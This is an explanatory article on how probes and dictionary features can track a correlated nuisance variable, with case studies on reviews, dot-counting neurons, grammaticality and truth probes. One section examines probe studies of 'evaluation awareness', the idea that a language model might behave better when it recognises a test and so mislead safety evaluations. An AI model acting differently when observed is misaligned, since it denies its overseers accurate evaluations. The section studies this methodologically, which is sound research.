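# Telling apart correlated variables in neural network representations with counterfactual and out-of-distribution inputs

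## Why an accurate probe can track the wrong variable

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They often claim that a layer represents whether a statement is true, or that a unit detects dogs, and their usual evidence is that the activations predict truth, or the presence of dogs, with high accuracy.

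An accurate probe can track the wrong variable because variables in real data are correlated. Restaurant reviews that praise the service tend to praise the food, and biographies of surgeons are mostly about men. Activations that predict one variable in such a pair will also predict the other fairly well. To find out which one the activations encode, a researcher needs inputs where the two variables don't follow their usual pattern. Some natural inputs have these rare combinations. A researcher can also make *counterfactual* inputs by changing one property and leaving the rest alone, or use *out-of-distribution* inputs, whose source or combination of variables was absent or rare in the training data.

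### Probes, units and dictionary elements

The most common tool is the *probe*, a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict a variable from a network's activations, without changing the network. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results to get one score per input. Researchers report either the probe's accuracy or its *AUROC*, which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

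One can also skip the training and look for a single unit that is active when the variable is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that many units respond to several unrelated concepts, which is why much recent work uses *sparse autoencoders* instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. It is trained without labels. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate an element most and names the element. The word *feature* can refer to a unit, a direction in activation space or a dictionary element whose activity people interpret as representing something.

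The *target*, T, is the variable that a probe or feature is said to track. A *nuisance*, N, is another variable that is correlated with T and could explain the same score.

Dictionary elements have the same problem as probes. *Feature Hedging*, by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), shows that when a dictionary has fewer elements than the network has underlying features, and those features are correlated, the autoencoder merges parts of them into one element. An element can therefore be a blend of T and N, and naming it introduces further errors. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested the 100 most likely "reasoning" elements in each of several models and layers by inserting the words that activate them most into text that contains no reasoning. Depending on the model and layer, between 45% and 90% of the elements became significantly more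 active, though some only weakly, so a good part of what those elements respond to is vocabulary.

### From "predicts" to "represents"

Whether prediction is enough for representation depends partly on what "representation" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the meanings current in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels: a state may carry information about something, it may carry that information in a usable form, or the system may actually use it. On the weakest reading, a state represents everything with which it reliably correlates. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one then represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture. A probe cannot track the wrong variable on this reading, because a probe that predicts T represents both T and the correlated N. People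 who label a probe "truth" or "deception" are using a stricter sense of representation.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the language model Qwen3-14B to tell deductive, inductive and abductive questions apart. At layer 32 of 40, it reached 100% accuracy on 750 questions. But each type of question came from its own benchmark, so training a probe to identify the benchmark would produce the same probe, with the same accuracy. When Sahoo and colleagues removed from the activations whatever a regression could predict from benchmark, number of answer options and response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that the probe had detected format.

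That conclusion is stronger than the regression allows. Benchmark and reasoning mode are perfectly correlated in these data, so removing one removes the other, and the same collapse would have occurred even if the network did represent reasoning mode. The data contain no deductive questions in the format of the inductive benchmark, nor any other mismatched pairing of reasoning mode and benchmark format. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks whose conditions differ in two respects at once: "no reanalysis can pull them apart", so someone has to build the missing condition.

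### A thousand reviews in four cells

The correlation is usually strong but not complete. Suppose a probe is meant to read off from a language model whether a restaurant review praises the service (T = 1) or complains about it (T = 0). The nuisance variable is whether the review praises the food (N = 1) or complains about it (N = 0). In a set of 1,000 reviews where the two agree 90% of the time, 450 might praise both, 450 complain about both, 50 praise only the service and 50 praise only the food.

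Suppose the probe's score equals N. The probe then doesn't use service at all, but it still classifies service correctly in 900 of the 1,000 reviews. It is wrong on the other 100, the *conflict cases*, where the correct answers for service and food differ. Its accuracy falls to 50% on a *crossed test set*, which has 250 reviews in each of the four cells.

A common control does not reveal that this score is misleading. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first, to check that the first probe is not just memorising. A probe that reads N would pass easily, with 90% accuracy on service and about 50% on random labels. The control shows that the activations contain real information, but that information can be about food rather than service.

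A score can also rank conflict cases perfectly while tracking the wrong variable. Among these cases, every review that praises the service complains about the food, so T and N are again perfectly correlated, but negatively. The score "minus N", which is higher when the reviewer dislikes the food, therefore ranks them perfectly without any information about service. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives this example and concludes that AUROC on conflict cases is "a stress test, not a validity measure". Anyone who searches a dictionary of many thousands of elements for the one that does best on conflict cases may well select "complains about the food".

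Requiring a good result on the original set as well removes that possibility. A score that depends only on N can't do well on both sets, because it would have to be higher for N = 1 on one set and higher for N = 0 on the other. So a score that does well on both carries some information about T, though it may also carry information about N.

### The mixed score

The score T + 0.5N is 1.5 for a review that praises both the service and the food, 1 for one that praises only the service, 0.5 for one that praises only the food, and 0 for one that praises neither. Every review with good service scores at least 1 and every other review at most 0.5, so the score ranks any selection of these reviews perfectly by service. Yet rewriting only the sentence about the food moves the score by 0.5, half the distance between the two service classes. Klein states the argument for T + αN with any α between 0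 and 1.

| Score | AUROC, 90% agreement | AUROC, crossed set | AUROC, conflict cases | Shift when only N changes, as a share of the class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 | no class gap to divide by |
| −N | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | no class gap to divide by |
| T | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| T + 0.5N | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

The last column is the *nuisance sensitivity*, which is measured relative to the class gap, the difference between the average scores of the two target classes. The class gap should be computed on a crossed set. On the original 1,000 reviews, the food adds to the gap and makes it 1.4 instead of 1, so the same edit would look like a shift of only 36% of the gap.

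Real scores are noisy, so mixing in the nuisance does affect the ranking. If both T and T + 0.5N have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the clean score has an AUROC of 0.92 on conflict cases and the mixed score has 0.76, because the nuisance cancels half the distance between the classes. On the crossed set, the AUROCs are 0.92 and 0.90, and a small test set could easily miss that difference. On the original reviews, the mixed score does better, at 0.97 against 0.92. Both the training procedure and a researcher who chooses a probe by its accuracy on data like the training data will therefore select the mixture.

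A probe can use a nuisance variable even when doing so does not improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for max-margin classifiers, which choose the direction that leaves the widest gap between the nearest cases of the two classes. Suppose a probe for service is trained on data with one axis for service and one for food, where all the positive cases are at (1, 1) and all the negative ones at (−1, −1). The service axis alone separates them without error and leaves a distance of 1 between the boundary and each class. The diagonal increases that distance to 1.41, so the classifier chooses it and gives food as much weight as service. The theorem holds even when the correlation is incomplete, as long as the nuisance variable separates the cases closest to the boundary of a classifier that uses only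 the target variable. It assumes that the two variables lie on separate axes in the representation, which is close to the most favorable setting for a probe.

A crossed set can reveal the mixture without any editing if we hold the target fixed and check whether the score still varies with the nuisance. Among reviews with good service, T + 0.5N separates good food from bad perfectly. Klein computes this separation as an AUROC for N within each target class. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it gives little information about the size of the nuisance effect, and in the noiseless case T + 0.001N would get the same result. It also compares different reviews, and those that praise the food may differ from the rest in length or tone, whereas an edit compares a review with a changed version of itself. The problem also occurs outside this arithmetic example. In three of four settings, Klein's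 edits showed up to several-fold differences in nuisance sensitivity between probes of equivalent accuracy.

### Decoding, tracking and use

So far we have asked which property of the input the probe's score tracks. People often confuse this question with two others, but evidence about one of the three does little to answer the other two.

T is decodable if some probe can recover it from the activations, which is a low bar. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports that a linear probe recovered two known input variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights, once the network was about 100 units wide. The input already contained the information, and a wide enough random transformation keeps it linearly decodable. High accuracy, even on a crossed set, therefore does not show that training taught the network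 anything about the variable.

What the score tracks in the input depends on the whole chain from text to activations to score. The mixed score tracks the wrong variable even though service is perfectly decodable. Klein deliberately measures only what a score tracks in a text and leaves open what the network computes with it.

A probe's score might follow T closely even if the network's later layers do not use the direction the probe reads. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes one way this can happen. In a finite sample, noise gives even an unused direction a small correlation with the target, and a probe without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) can exploit that correlation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the literature often conflates forming a representation with using it, and ask that any claim name the model,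 the layer, the feature and the evaluation data.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between what a probe decodes and what the model uses. It splits a probe for true and false statements in the model Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder elements. Of the 100 elements most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting elements on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for elements that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The 27% is a best case. When the lists came from one half of the statements and the deletions were tested on the other half, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. Elements on both lists still had more effect than those that mattered only to the probe, but the difference was modest, and the probe-only elements evidently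 affected the answers too.

To test whether a network uses a variable, researchers need to change its activations. In an interchange intervention, for example, they copy part of the activations from one input into the network's run on another and observe the output.

### Where the correlation lies

When a probe fails a test because it confuses service with food, the network itself often does not confuse them. T and N may be correlated in the probe's training data, the network's, or both, but only a correlation in the network's training data can affect what the network learned.

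Kumar and colleagues trained a network to spot contradictions between sentences, using only examples without negation words such as "no" and "never", and then probed it for the presence of negation. The probe scored about 50% on data in which negation and contradiction were unrelated, so it found no usable trace of negation. Its accuracy rose as they increased the correlation between the two in the probe's data, even though the network had not changed, because the probe was detecting contradiction.

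In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) also kept their networks frozen. They trained probes and autoencoders on sentences, varying only the correlation between concepts such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter. The probes' scores matched the true labels about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, but the match got worse beyond that. (The thousand reviews above have a correlation of 0.8.) They note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that even a couple of exceptions to the correlation make separation possible in theory.

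Klein's results also suggest that probes learn such associations from their training data rather than from ordinary language. In the Amazon reviews Klein used, writers refer to themselves about equally often in positive and negative reviews, while negation words are about twice as common in negative ones. When Klein trained sentiment probes on data where each feature had the same artificial correlation with sentiment, the probes picked up first-person wording at least as much as negation. If they had inherited the association from ordinary language, they should have picked up negation more. Training the probes on uncorrelated data removed most of the systematic effect.

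This kind of fault is comparatively easy to repair by retraining the probe on a crossed set. If the new probe separates T from N, the network's activations distinguished them all along. If it cannot, the network may have merged the two, perhaps because nothing in its training data required it to distinguish them, or it may represent the difference in a form that a linear probe misses. Resampling the probe's data cannot settle which is true. The network's training data does affect its activations. Lee and colleagues describe work in which a relation such as country to capital took a linear form when the pairs often occurred together in the training text, but not when they rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. Nobody can retrain public language models with the correlation removed, which is one reason to work with small networks and synthetic data, where a researcher controls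 both the network's training data and the probe's data.

| Kind of test | Cells or changes it supplies | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed test set | All four combinations of T and N, in equal numbers | Decoding without help from N; tracking, if one also compares scores at fixed T |
| Test set with the correlation reversed | Mostly or only the two conflict cells | Tracking, provided the score also passes on the original data |
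| Counterfactual edit of a text | The same input with only N, or only T, changed | Tracking |
| Cue-conflict image | The shape of one class with the texture of another | Tracking, by a feature or by the network's own answer |
| Synthetic data or game | Any cell in any proportion, in the network's own training data too | Decoding and tracking; also what the network learned |
| Intervention on activations | The same input with part of the activations replaced or removed | Use |

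## Crossed datasets: number, grammaticality and test-like prompts

The crossed set of reviews is the smallest example of a *factorial design*, a design that pairs every value of the target variable with every value of the nuisance variable. Averaging over one variable cancels its contribution and leaves the effect of the other.

The design yields three quantities for a unit's activity or a probe's score. The *main effect* of T is the average change in the score when T changes, taken over all values of N. The main effect of N is the average change when N changes, taken over all values of T. The *interaction* is the amount by which the effect of T depends on N. For the mixed score T + 0.5N, the main effects are 1 and 0.5 and the interaction is zero. For a unit that is active only when a review praises both service and food, the main effects are 0.5 each, but praise for the service adds 1 when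 the food is good and nothing when it is bad. The main effect of service alone would make this unit look like a weak service unit. A feature tracks T alone if the main effect of T is large and the other two quantities are close to zero.

### Counting dots

Neuroscientists faced this problem well before interpretability researchers, when they looked for neurons that respond to the number of objects in view. Sixteen dots usually cover more of the screen than eight, or are smaller or closer together. A neuron that responds more to sixteen dots might be responding to any of these differences.

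Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, recorded 57 neurons in the parietal cortex of two monkeys while they viewed between 2 and 32 dots. Some sets of images balanced the number of lit pixels across numbers, while others balanced dot size or density, and every number appeared in red, green and blue. The activity of 31 neurons rose or fell steadily with number. For 14 of these, the experimenters mixed all the image types in one session. Over the whole range of numbers, the firing rate fell by about 12 spikes per second in seven of them and rose by 24 in the other seven. Pixel count, dot size and density had no significant effect in either group.

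Colour did have an effect. The neurons that preferred large numbers fired 15 spikes per second more for red dots than for green or blue ones, well over half of their number effect. Colour can't explain the number effect, because the design crossed the two variables and the effect remained at about 20 spikes per second with colour in the model. But these neurons are mixed scores in the sense of the previous section, and the paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes the responses as independent of colour. With seven neurons per group, the absence of a significant effect is also weak evidence that there is none. For example, the estimate for density in the first group was 4.1, with a confidence interval from −3.8 to 11.9.

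### Number-selective units in a network

Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, applied the same approach to an image classifier that had been trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories but not to count. They showed it 600 images of zero to four dots from three stimulus sets. In the standard set, all dots had the same radius. The first control set kept total dot area, density and brightness constant across numbers, and the second used dots of random shapes inside a triangular outline.

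They then ran a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) on each unit of the last convolutional layer. It splits the variation in a unit's activity into parts due to number, stimulus set and their interaction, plus the variation left among images with the same number and stimulus set. Each of the first three parts is tested against this remaining variation. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) but stimulus set and the interaction did not. Of the 37,632 units, 3,939 (10.47%) met this criterion.

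Two of the criterion's three conditions require a test to find no effect, which is a weakness because a test can also miss a real effect when there are too few images. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, had already examined this problem in an earlier experiment by Nasr and colleagues, which used seven images for each combination of number and stimulus set and found 9.6% of units selective. When Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis with 20 images per combination, the share fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. They concluded that the selective units were an artifact of the small sample and that the network has no number sense.

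The first half of that conclusion is right, but the second doesn't follow. If the test's assumptions hold, a unit that responds at random passes all three conditions about 1% of the time, however many images there are. So most of the original 9.6% probably did respond to number, and the extra images showed that they also responded to the stimulus set. With enough images, any nonzero nuisance effect becomes significant, so only units with no nuisance effect at all can meet the criterion. It would be better to report the sizes of the three effects, which do not change systematically with sample size.

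The decline is not inevitable. Nasr and Nieder used 600 images, or 40 per combination if they divided them evenly, and 10% of units still passed, though with a narrower range of numbers. A classifier using only the selective units could tell whether two images had the same number of dots with 80% accuracy, and it did equally well on each control set alone. A group of units can therefore carry information about number that holds across the stimulus sets even if few of its members are pure.

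These units appear even without training on photographs. Nasr and Nieder found more of them before training (16.91%) than after, and Zhang and Wu found 12.8% in a network with random weights.

Passing a crossed test is also weak evidence of how a network handles values outside the design. Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same architecture to name the number of dots, using 9,600 images from the three stimulus sets. About 60% of its units met the ANOVA criterion even with 100 images per combination, and the network named the number correctly in 95.6% of new images of the same kind. When they made the dot sizes vary 50% more than in training, accuracy fell to 64.2%. Accuracy stayed high for up to four dots and declined for larger numbers. The network had learned to ignore dot size within the range of its training images.

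### Variables that geometry binds together

The controls for dot images come in several sets because no single set can hold everything but number constant. The total area of the dots equals their number times the average area of one dot, so doubling the number must change the total area, the average dot area or both. Similarly, the area of the field, the region over which the dots are spread, equals the number of dots times the *sparsity*, the space per dot, which is the inverse of density. An image with twice the dots, the same dot size and the same total area is therefore impossible, whereas restaurant reviews that praise the service and complain about the food are only rare.

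DeWind and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2015. On a logarithmic scale the products become sums, so log total area = log number + log dot area. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* and *A neural basis for the visual sense of number and its development* both build their images in the resulting space, which has three axes at right angles to each other:

- number: the logarithm of the number of dots
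- size: log dot area + log total area
- spacing: log sparsity + log field area

An experimenter can vary the number of dots while holding size and spacing fixed, but this spreads the unavoidable changes across other features. If the number doubles, total area and field area each grow by a factor of 1.41, while dot area and sparsity each shrink by the same factor.

The space is useful because every other quantity is a direction in it. Log total area is half of number plus half of size, so a network that really compares total areas will show equal coefficients for number and size in a regression. The log of the dots' total perimeter is, up to a constant, three quarters number and one quarter size. That direction is only 18 degrees from the number axis, so perimeter is hard to rule out as a nuisance variable.

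*Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2020) compares 40 people with 144 neural networks in this space. The networks first learned the statistics of dot images without labels, and a linear classifier was then trained to pick which of two images had more dots. The three regression coefficients for each person or network define a direction, and the smaller its angle to a quantity's axis, the better that quantity describes the choices. After a single pass through the images, the networks' choices were closer to total perimeter (11.7 degrees) than to number (15.6 degrees). After 200 passes, they were 4.5 degrees from number and 16 from perimeter. People were 10.8 degrees from number, and only 5 of the 40 showed no measurable influence of size or spacing.

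Crossing removes the correlation from the images but doesn't change the responder's habits, so it can expose those habits. In an earlier experiment, Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012, *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*) arranged dots so that no single visual property was informative about number, but people's estimates still depended on those properties.

No dataset can separate "tracks number" from "tracks total area divided by dot area", because total area divided by dot area is the number of dots. Castaldi, Piazza and colleagues (2019), in *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities*, describe a long dispute over whether brains extract number directly or work it out from such quantities. The dispute is about the computation, since both sides agree on what the result tracks. In a brain-imaging study, Castaldi and colleagues crossed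 number, dot size and field area. These three determine total area and density, so they handled those two with multiple regression. Number still explained part of the activity patterns beyond the other four quantities. The number signal also became stronger when people attended to number, which they take as evidence that the brain represents number explicitly.

The choice of nuisance variable can decide the outcome of a comparison. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a version of the image classifier AlexNet trained on photographs with an untrained copy. The two were similar on the usual measures. In the trained network 5.7% of units were number-selective, against 7.7% in the untrained one, and a linear classifier on their activations picked the image with more dots in 85.4% of cases for the trained network and 84.5% for the untrained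 one. Cho and colleagues then used black and white dots and crossed the total number of dots with the proportion that were white. They tested whether a linear readout could pick the image with the higher proportion of white dots when that image had fewer white dots. It was correct in 60.6% of cases with the trained network and 49.9% with the untrained one. A readout based only on the count of white dots would have scored 0%, so the untrained network's result suggests that the readout used a mixture of the two cues, or that the network carried too little information about either at this level of difficulty. In all 12 architectures they tested, training on images moved the directions for number and proportion further apart.

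### Grammatical but implausible

Researchers can usually write sentences for combinations of variables that a language dataset lacks, because no geometric constraint rules them out. Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable and sound odd, so a probe for grammaticality might be tracking general oddness. Researchers can test this by including sentences like "The stone drinks the letter", which is grammatical but makes no sense, and its ungrammatical partner "The stone drink the letter". A probe that tracks general oddness should classify both as ungrammatical and fail to tell them apart.

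Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, ran this test on 25 language models with a simple probe whose direction is the average activation for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones. They fitted the probes on plausible sentences and tested them on both plausible and implausible ones. Accuracy was on average only 1.06 percentage points lower on the implausible sentences, and the largest drop for any model was 4.34 points.

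That difference is small partly because accuracy was low overall. Many combinations of fitting and test data leave these probes close to 50%, where accuracy has no room to fall, and even the five strongest models averaged only about 67% on English. A more informative figure is that when a probe succeeded on plausible sentences, it also succeeded on the matching implausible ones 90.2% of the time.

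In factorial terms, this experiment mostly tests the interaction, because it measures whether grammaticality separates equally well at both levels of plausibility. It is a weaker test of the main effect of plausibility, meaning how much the score changes when a sentence stops making sense but remains grammatical. In another experiment that bears on this effect, Li and Kim applied the grammaticality probes to datasets with contrasts such as plausible versus implausible events and true versus false statements. The probes succeeded in 11.2% of cases, compared with 55.9% on other grammatical contrasts. They conclude that the probe direction is a composite in which grammaticality dominates.

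They also varied the correlation between probability and grammaticality in the probe's training data. In one version, they drew the grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to label less probable sentences as grammatical. The largest drop in accuracy for any model was 3.19 points, which is good evidence that these probes don't depend much on sentence probability.

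### Prompts that look like tests

A language model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test, which would make safety evaluations misleading. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*, and some of the evidence for it comes from probes that separate benchmark questions from ordinary users' requests. But the two also differ in format, since benchmark questions often have lettered answer options and follow a rigid template.

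*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) crossed context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or free-form) and trained logistic-regression probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe was trained only on the two usual cells, benchmark questions and free-form user requests, with 1,076 prompts per cell, matched for length. A second probe was trained on all four cells. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

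| Cell | Source of the prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT requests that the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
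| Deployment, free-form | Users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the standard probe, the main effect is 97 percentage points for format and 2 for context. Its accuracy is 51% when all four cells are weighted equally. For a probe trained on all four cells, the main effect is 3 points for format and 96 for context. The figures were nearly the same at other layers.

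Devbunova checked several alternative explanations for the 94.5%. The probe classified almost none of the requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in a formal academic tone without the benchmark template, so it was not responding to formality. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally contained answers. Before Devbunova corrected this, the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. A filled-in answer evidently lowers the score a great deal, so it is another nuisance variable.

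The result for the standard probe is convincing, because the two deployment cells contain the same requests and differ mainly in format. The labels are still debatable. A user's question with four lettered options looks like a test item, and nothing in the text reveals where it came from, so a model could reasonably infer that it is a test. The experiment shows that the probe's output tracks format rather than origin when the two disagree.

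The second probe's success is much less informative. Both deployment cells come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation cell does, so context is perfectly correlated with source across the four cells. The probe could separate them by topic, or by whether the text is a request to an assistant. The MuTual prompts make this quite likely. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue, which has little to indicate a test without the question and answer options. Devbunova calls these prompts an approximation, but the probe classified every one as evaluation. They are also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the two cells of the standard probe. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the benchmark-style deployment prompts, and its style may be recognizable.

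The held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the test could not detect any of this. Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as "evaluation". This also suggests the same problem, since a probe for evaluation in general might be expected to catch some, but it is not conclusive because users do send harmful requests in earnest. The 7.2% therefore shows that the second probe stopped relying on format. Showing that it detects context would require crossing context with source as well, for example by using real users' messages as test items, or at least testing the probe on evaluation and deployment prompts from sources absent from its training data.

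Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had a range of open models classify Devbunova's prompts. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.508 on the crossed set, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. These two models relied mostly on format, as the standard probe had.

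Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the models' activations contain a signal for evaluation that does not depend on format. Their main evidence comes from a logistic-regression probe that they trained on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations, using questions about whether the model is under its developers' oversight. On rewritten versions of held-out questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher.

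These rewrites are a weak control for this purpose. In the reported probe test, they add the same instructions to every question, such as an opening statement that the assistant is undergoing testing. They leave unchanged any wording or topic that distinguishes the evaluation questions from the deployment questions, so a probe that relies on those differences would also pass the test. A simpler probe, based on the difference between class averages, stayed near chance on the same data. Nayan and colleagues take this to rule out leakage between training and test items, but logistic regression can pick up a faint cue that a difference of averages misses.

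In their more relevant result, they trained probes on a separate set of contrasting prompts and applied them to Devbunova's crossed set. For ten Gemma models, the AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, but the average over layers was only 0.46 to 0.60. Choosing the best of several dozen layers by its test score inflates the first range. There may be some signal here, but the scores are far below 0.98, and the crossed set still confounds context with source.

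### Adjusting for a correlation instead of breaking it

Researchers often can't build the missing cells, as with patient data. They then fit a regression that includes both T and N to estimate the effect of each with the other held fixed. How well this works depends on the number of conflict cases. If r is the correlation between T and N, the sampling variance of each coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be in a crossed set of the same size. A thousand reviews in which service and food agree 90% of the time give estimates about as precise as 360 crossed reviews would. At 98% agreement, they are equivalent to only 78. At 100%, as with the reasoning-mode probe in the previous section, the regression cannot separate the variables.

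If only one of the two conflict cells is empty, the regression returns an answer, but only under the assumption that T and N do not interact, which cannot be checked from the data.

A second difficulty remains even when the coefficients are precise. Suppose a unit's activity is T + N, where both variables have the same variance and their correlation is 0.8. Either variable alone then explains 90% of the variance in the activity, and adding the other explains the remaining 10%. So 10% of the variance is unique to T, 10% is unique to N, and the data don't determine how to divide the shared 80% between them.

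*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) uses a convention to divide the variance that concepts share. The method takes a layer's activations, a list of labeled concepts and the outcome the network predicts. It finds the combinations of concepts that vary most strongly with combinations of activations. For each combination, it then ranks the concepts by weight and adds them to a regression in that order, so the strongest concept receives all the variance it shares with weaker ones. The result is a percentage for each concept and a percentage that no concept explains. For a unit that computes T + 0.99N, the rule would give T about 90% and N about 10%, although the unit uses them almost equally.

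The convention does reduce false positives. Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without microscope-lens artifacts, then inserted the artifact into the test images so that its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers at every correlation, which was correct because the artifact was absent from training. The share assigned by a linear probe rose to as much as 12%. But the convention would also tend to hide a minor shortcut that the network does use, if the shortcut is highly correlated with the outcome. In simulations with known answers, ICON misallocated 22% of the total importance in the second-to-last layer and 34% in the layer before it, compared with 39% and 52% for the best alternatives.

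Rane and colleagues recommend checking ICON's results with other tests, and two of their own checks used data with the correlation removed or altered. In one, a network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy (chance is 50%), and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, as expected if sex had supplied most of the signal.

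The other check concerned a network that estimates age from brain scans. Rane and colleagues selected eight concepts that ICON or a linear probe had ranked highly and tried to construct an out-of-distribution test set for each. They succeeded for six, and the network's error did not change significantly on any of them. They could not construct one for scan date or for employment status, which the probe had ranked highest after age. Employment was difficult probably in part because few people in their seventies still work. In a statistical test that adjusted for age and the other concepts, the network's estimates depended on scan date but showed no significant dependence on employment. Rane and colleagues could not confirm either result with an out-of-distribution test because too few participants broke the usual pattern.

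## Test sets where the correlation reverses: truth, probability and negation

Cases that break the usual pattern are much easier to produce for factual statements than for brain scans. Adding "not" to "The city of Paris is in France" makes the sentence false but leaves the topic and nearly all the words unchanged. Researchers have used such sentences to test the claim that language models have a *truth direction*, a direction in activation space along which true statements score higher than false ones. A probe that reads this direction could flag false statements that nobody has checked, so it matters whether such probes track truth or something that usually accompanies it.

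### Four variables that agree until someone writes "not"

At least three variables other than truth could explain a high score on simple factual statements. One is how probable the text is. Another is close association, where the sentence mentions two things that belong together, like Paris and France. The third is truth multiplied by polarity, where truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and polarity is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one.

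| Sentence | Truth | Probable text | Close association | Truth × polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | − | − | − | − |
| Paris is not in France | − | + | + | + |
| Paris is not in Japan | + | − | − | − |

On affirmative sentences like these, all four variables agree. On negated sentences, truth has the opposite sign from the other three.

Association and truth × polarity agree in every row, so negation can't separate them. A feature that matches truth × polarity might not be computed from truth, because association requires only the knowledge that Paris and France go together. Separating the two requires sentences such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false although its words are closely associated.

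### Probes that failed on negated sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe, a small neural network that reads a language model's activations near the end of a statement. They trained it on LLaMA 30b's activations for statements about six of seven topics and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the topic and layer.

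Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements about science and about companies. About half of the negations were true, so guessing would give 50%. The probes scored 37–41% on science and 43–56% on companies, with five of the six results below 50%. When they added the affirmative versions of the test statements and the negations from the other topic to the training data, accuracy rose only to 53–60% on science and 57–63% on companies. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sets.

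That conclusion is fair for the original probes, but the retrained ones are a weaker test than they seem. For the science statements, the new training data had about 16,000 affirmative statements and only 550 negated ones, so truth and the other candidate variables still agreed in 97% of cases.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. CCS trains a probe to score statements between 0 and 1 so that the scores of a statement and its negation add up to about 1 and one of them is close to 0. Truth meets both conditions, but so does "contains no negation", which is what the probes had learned in two of the three layers examined. In the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and accuracy on truth was 55%. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by normalising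 the activations of the two groups separately, but the normalisation did not help here. Consistency requirements of this kind can't pick out truth, because other properties meet them too. For example, the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its own negation also add up to 1.

### Inversion and chance

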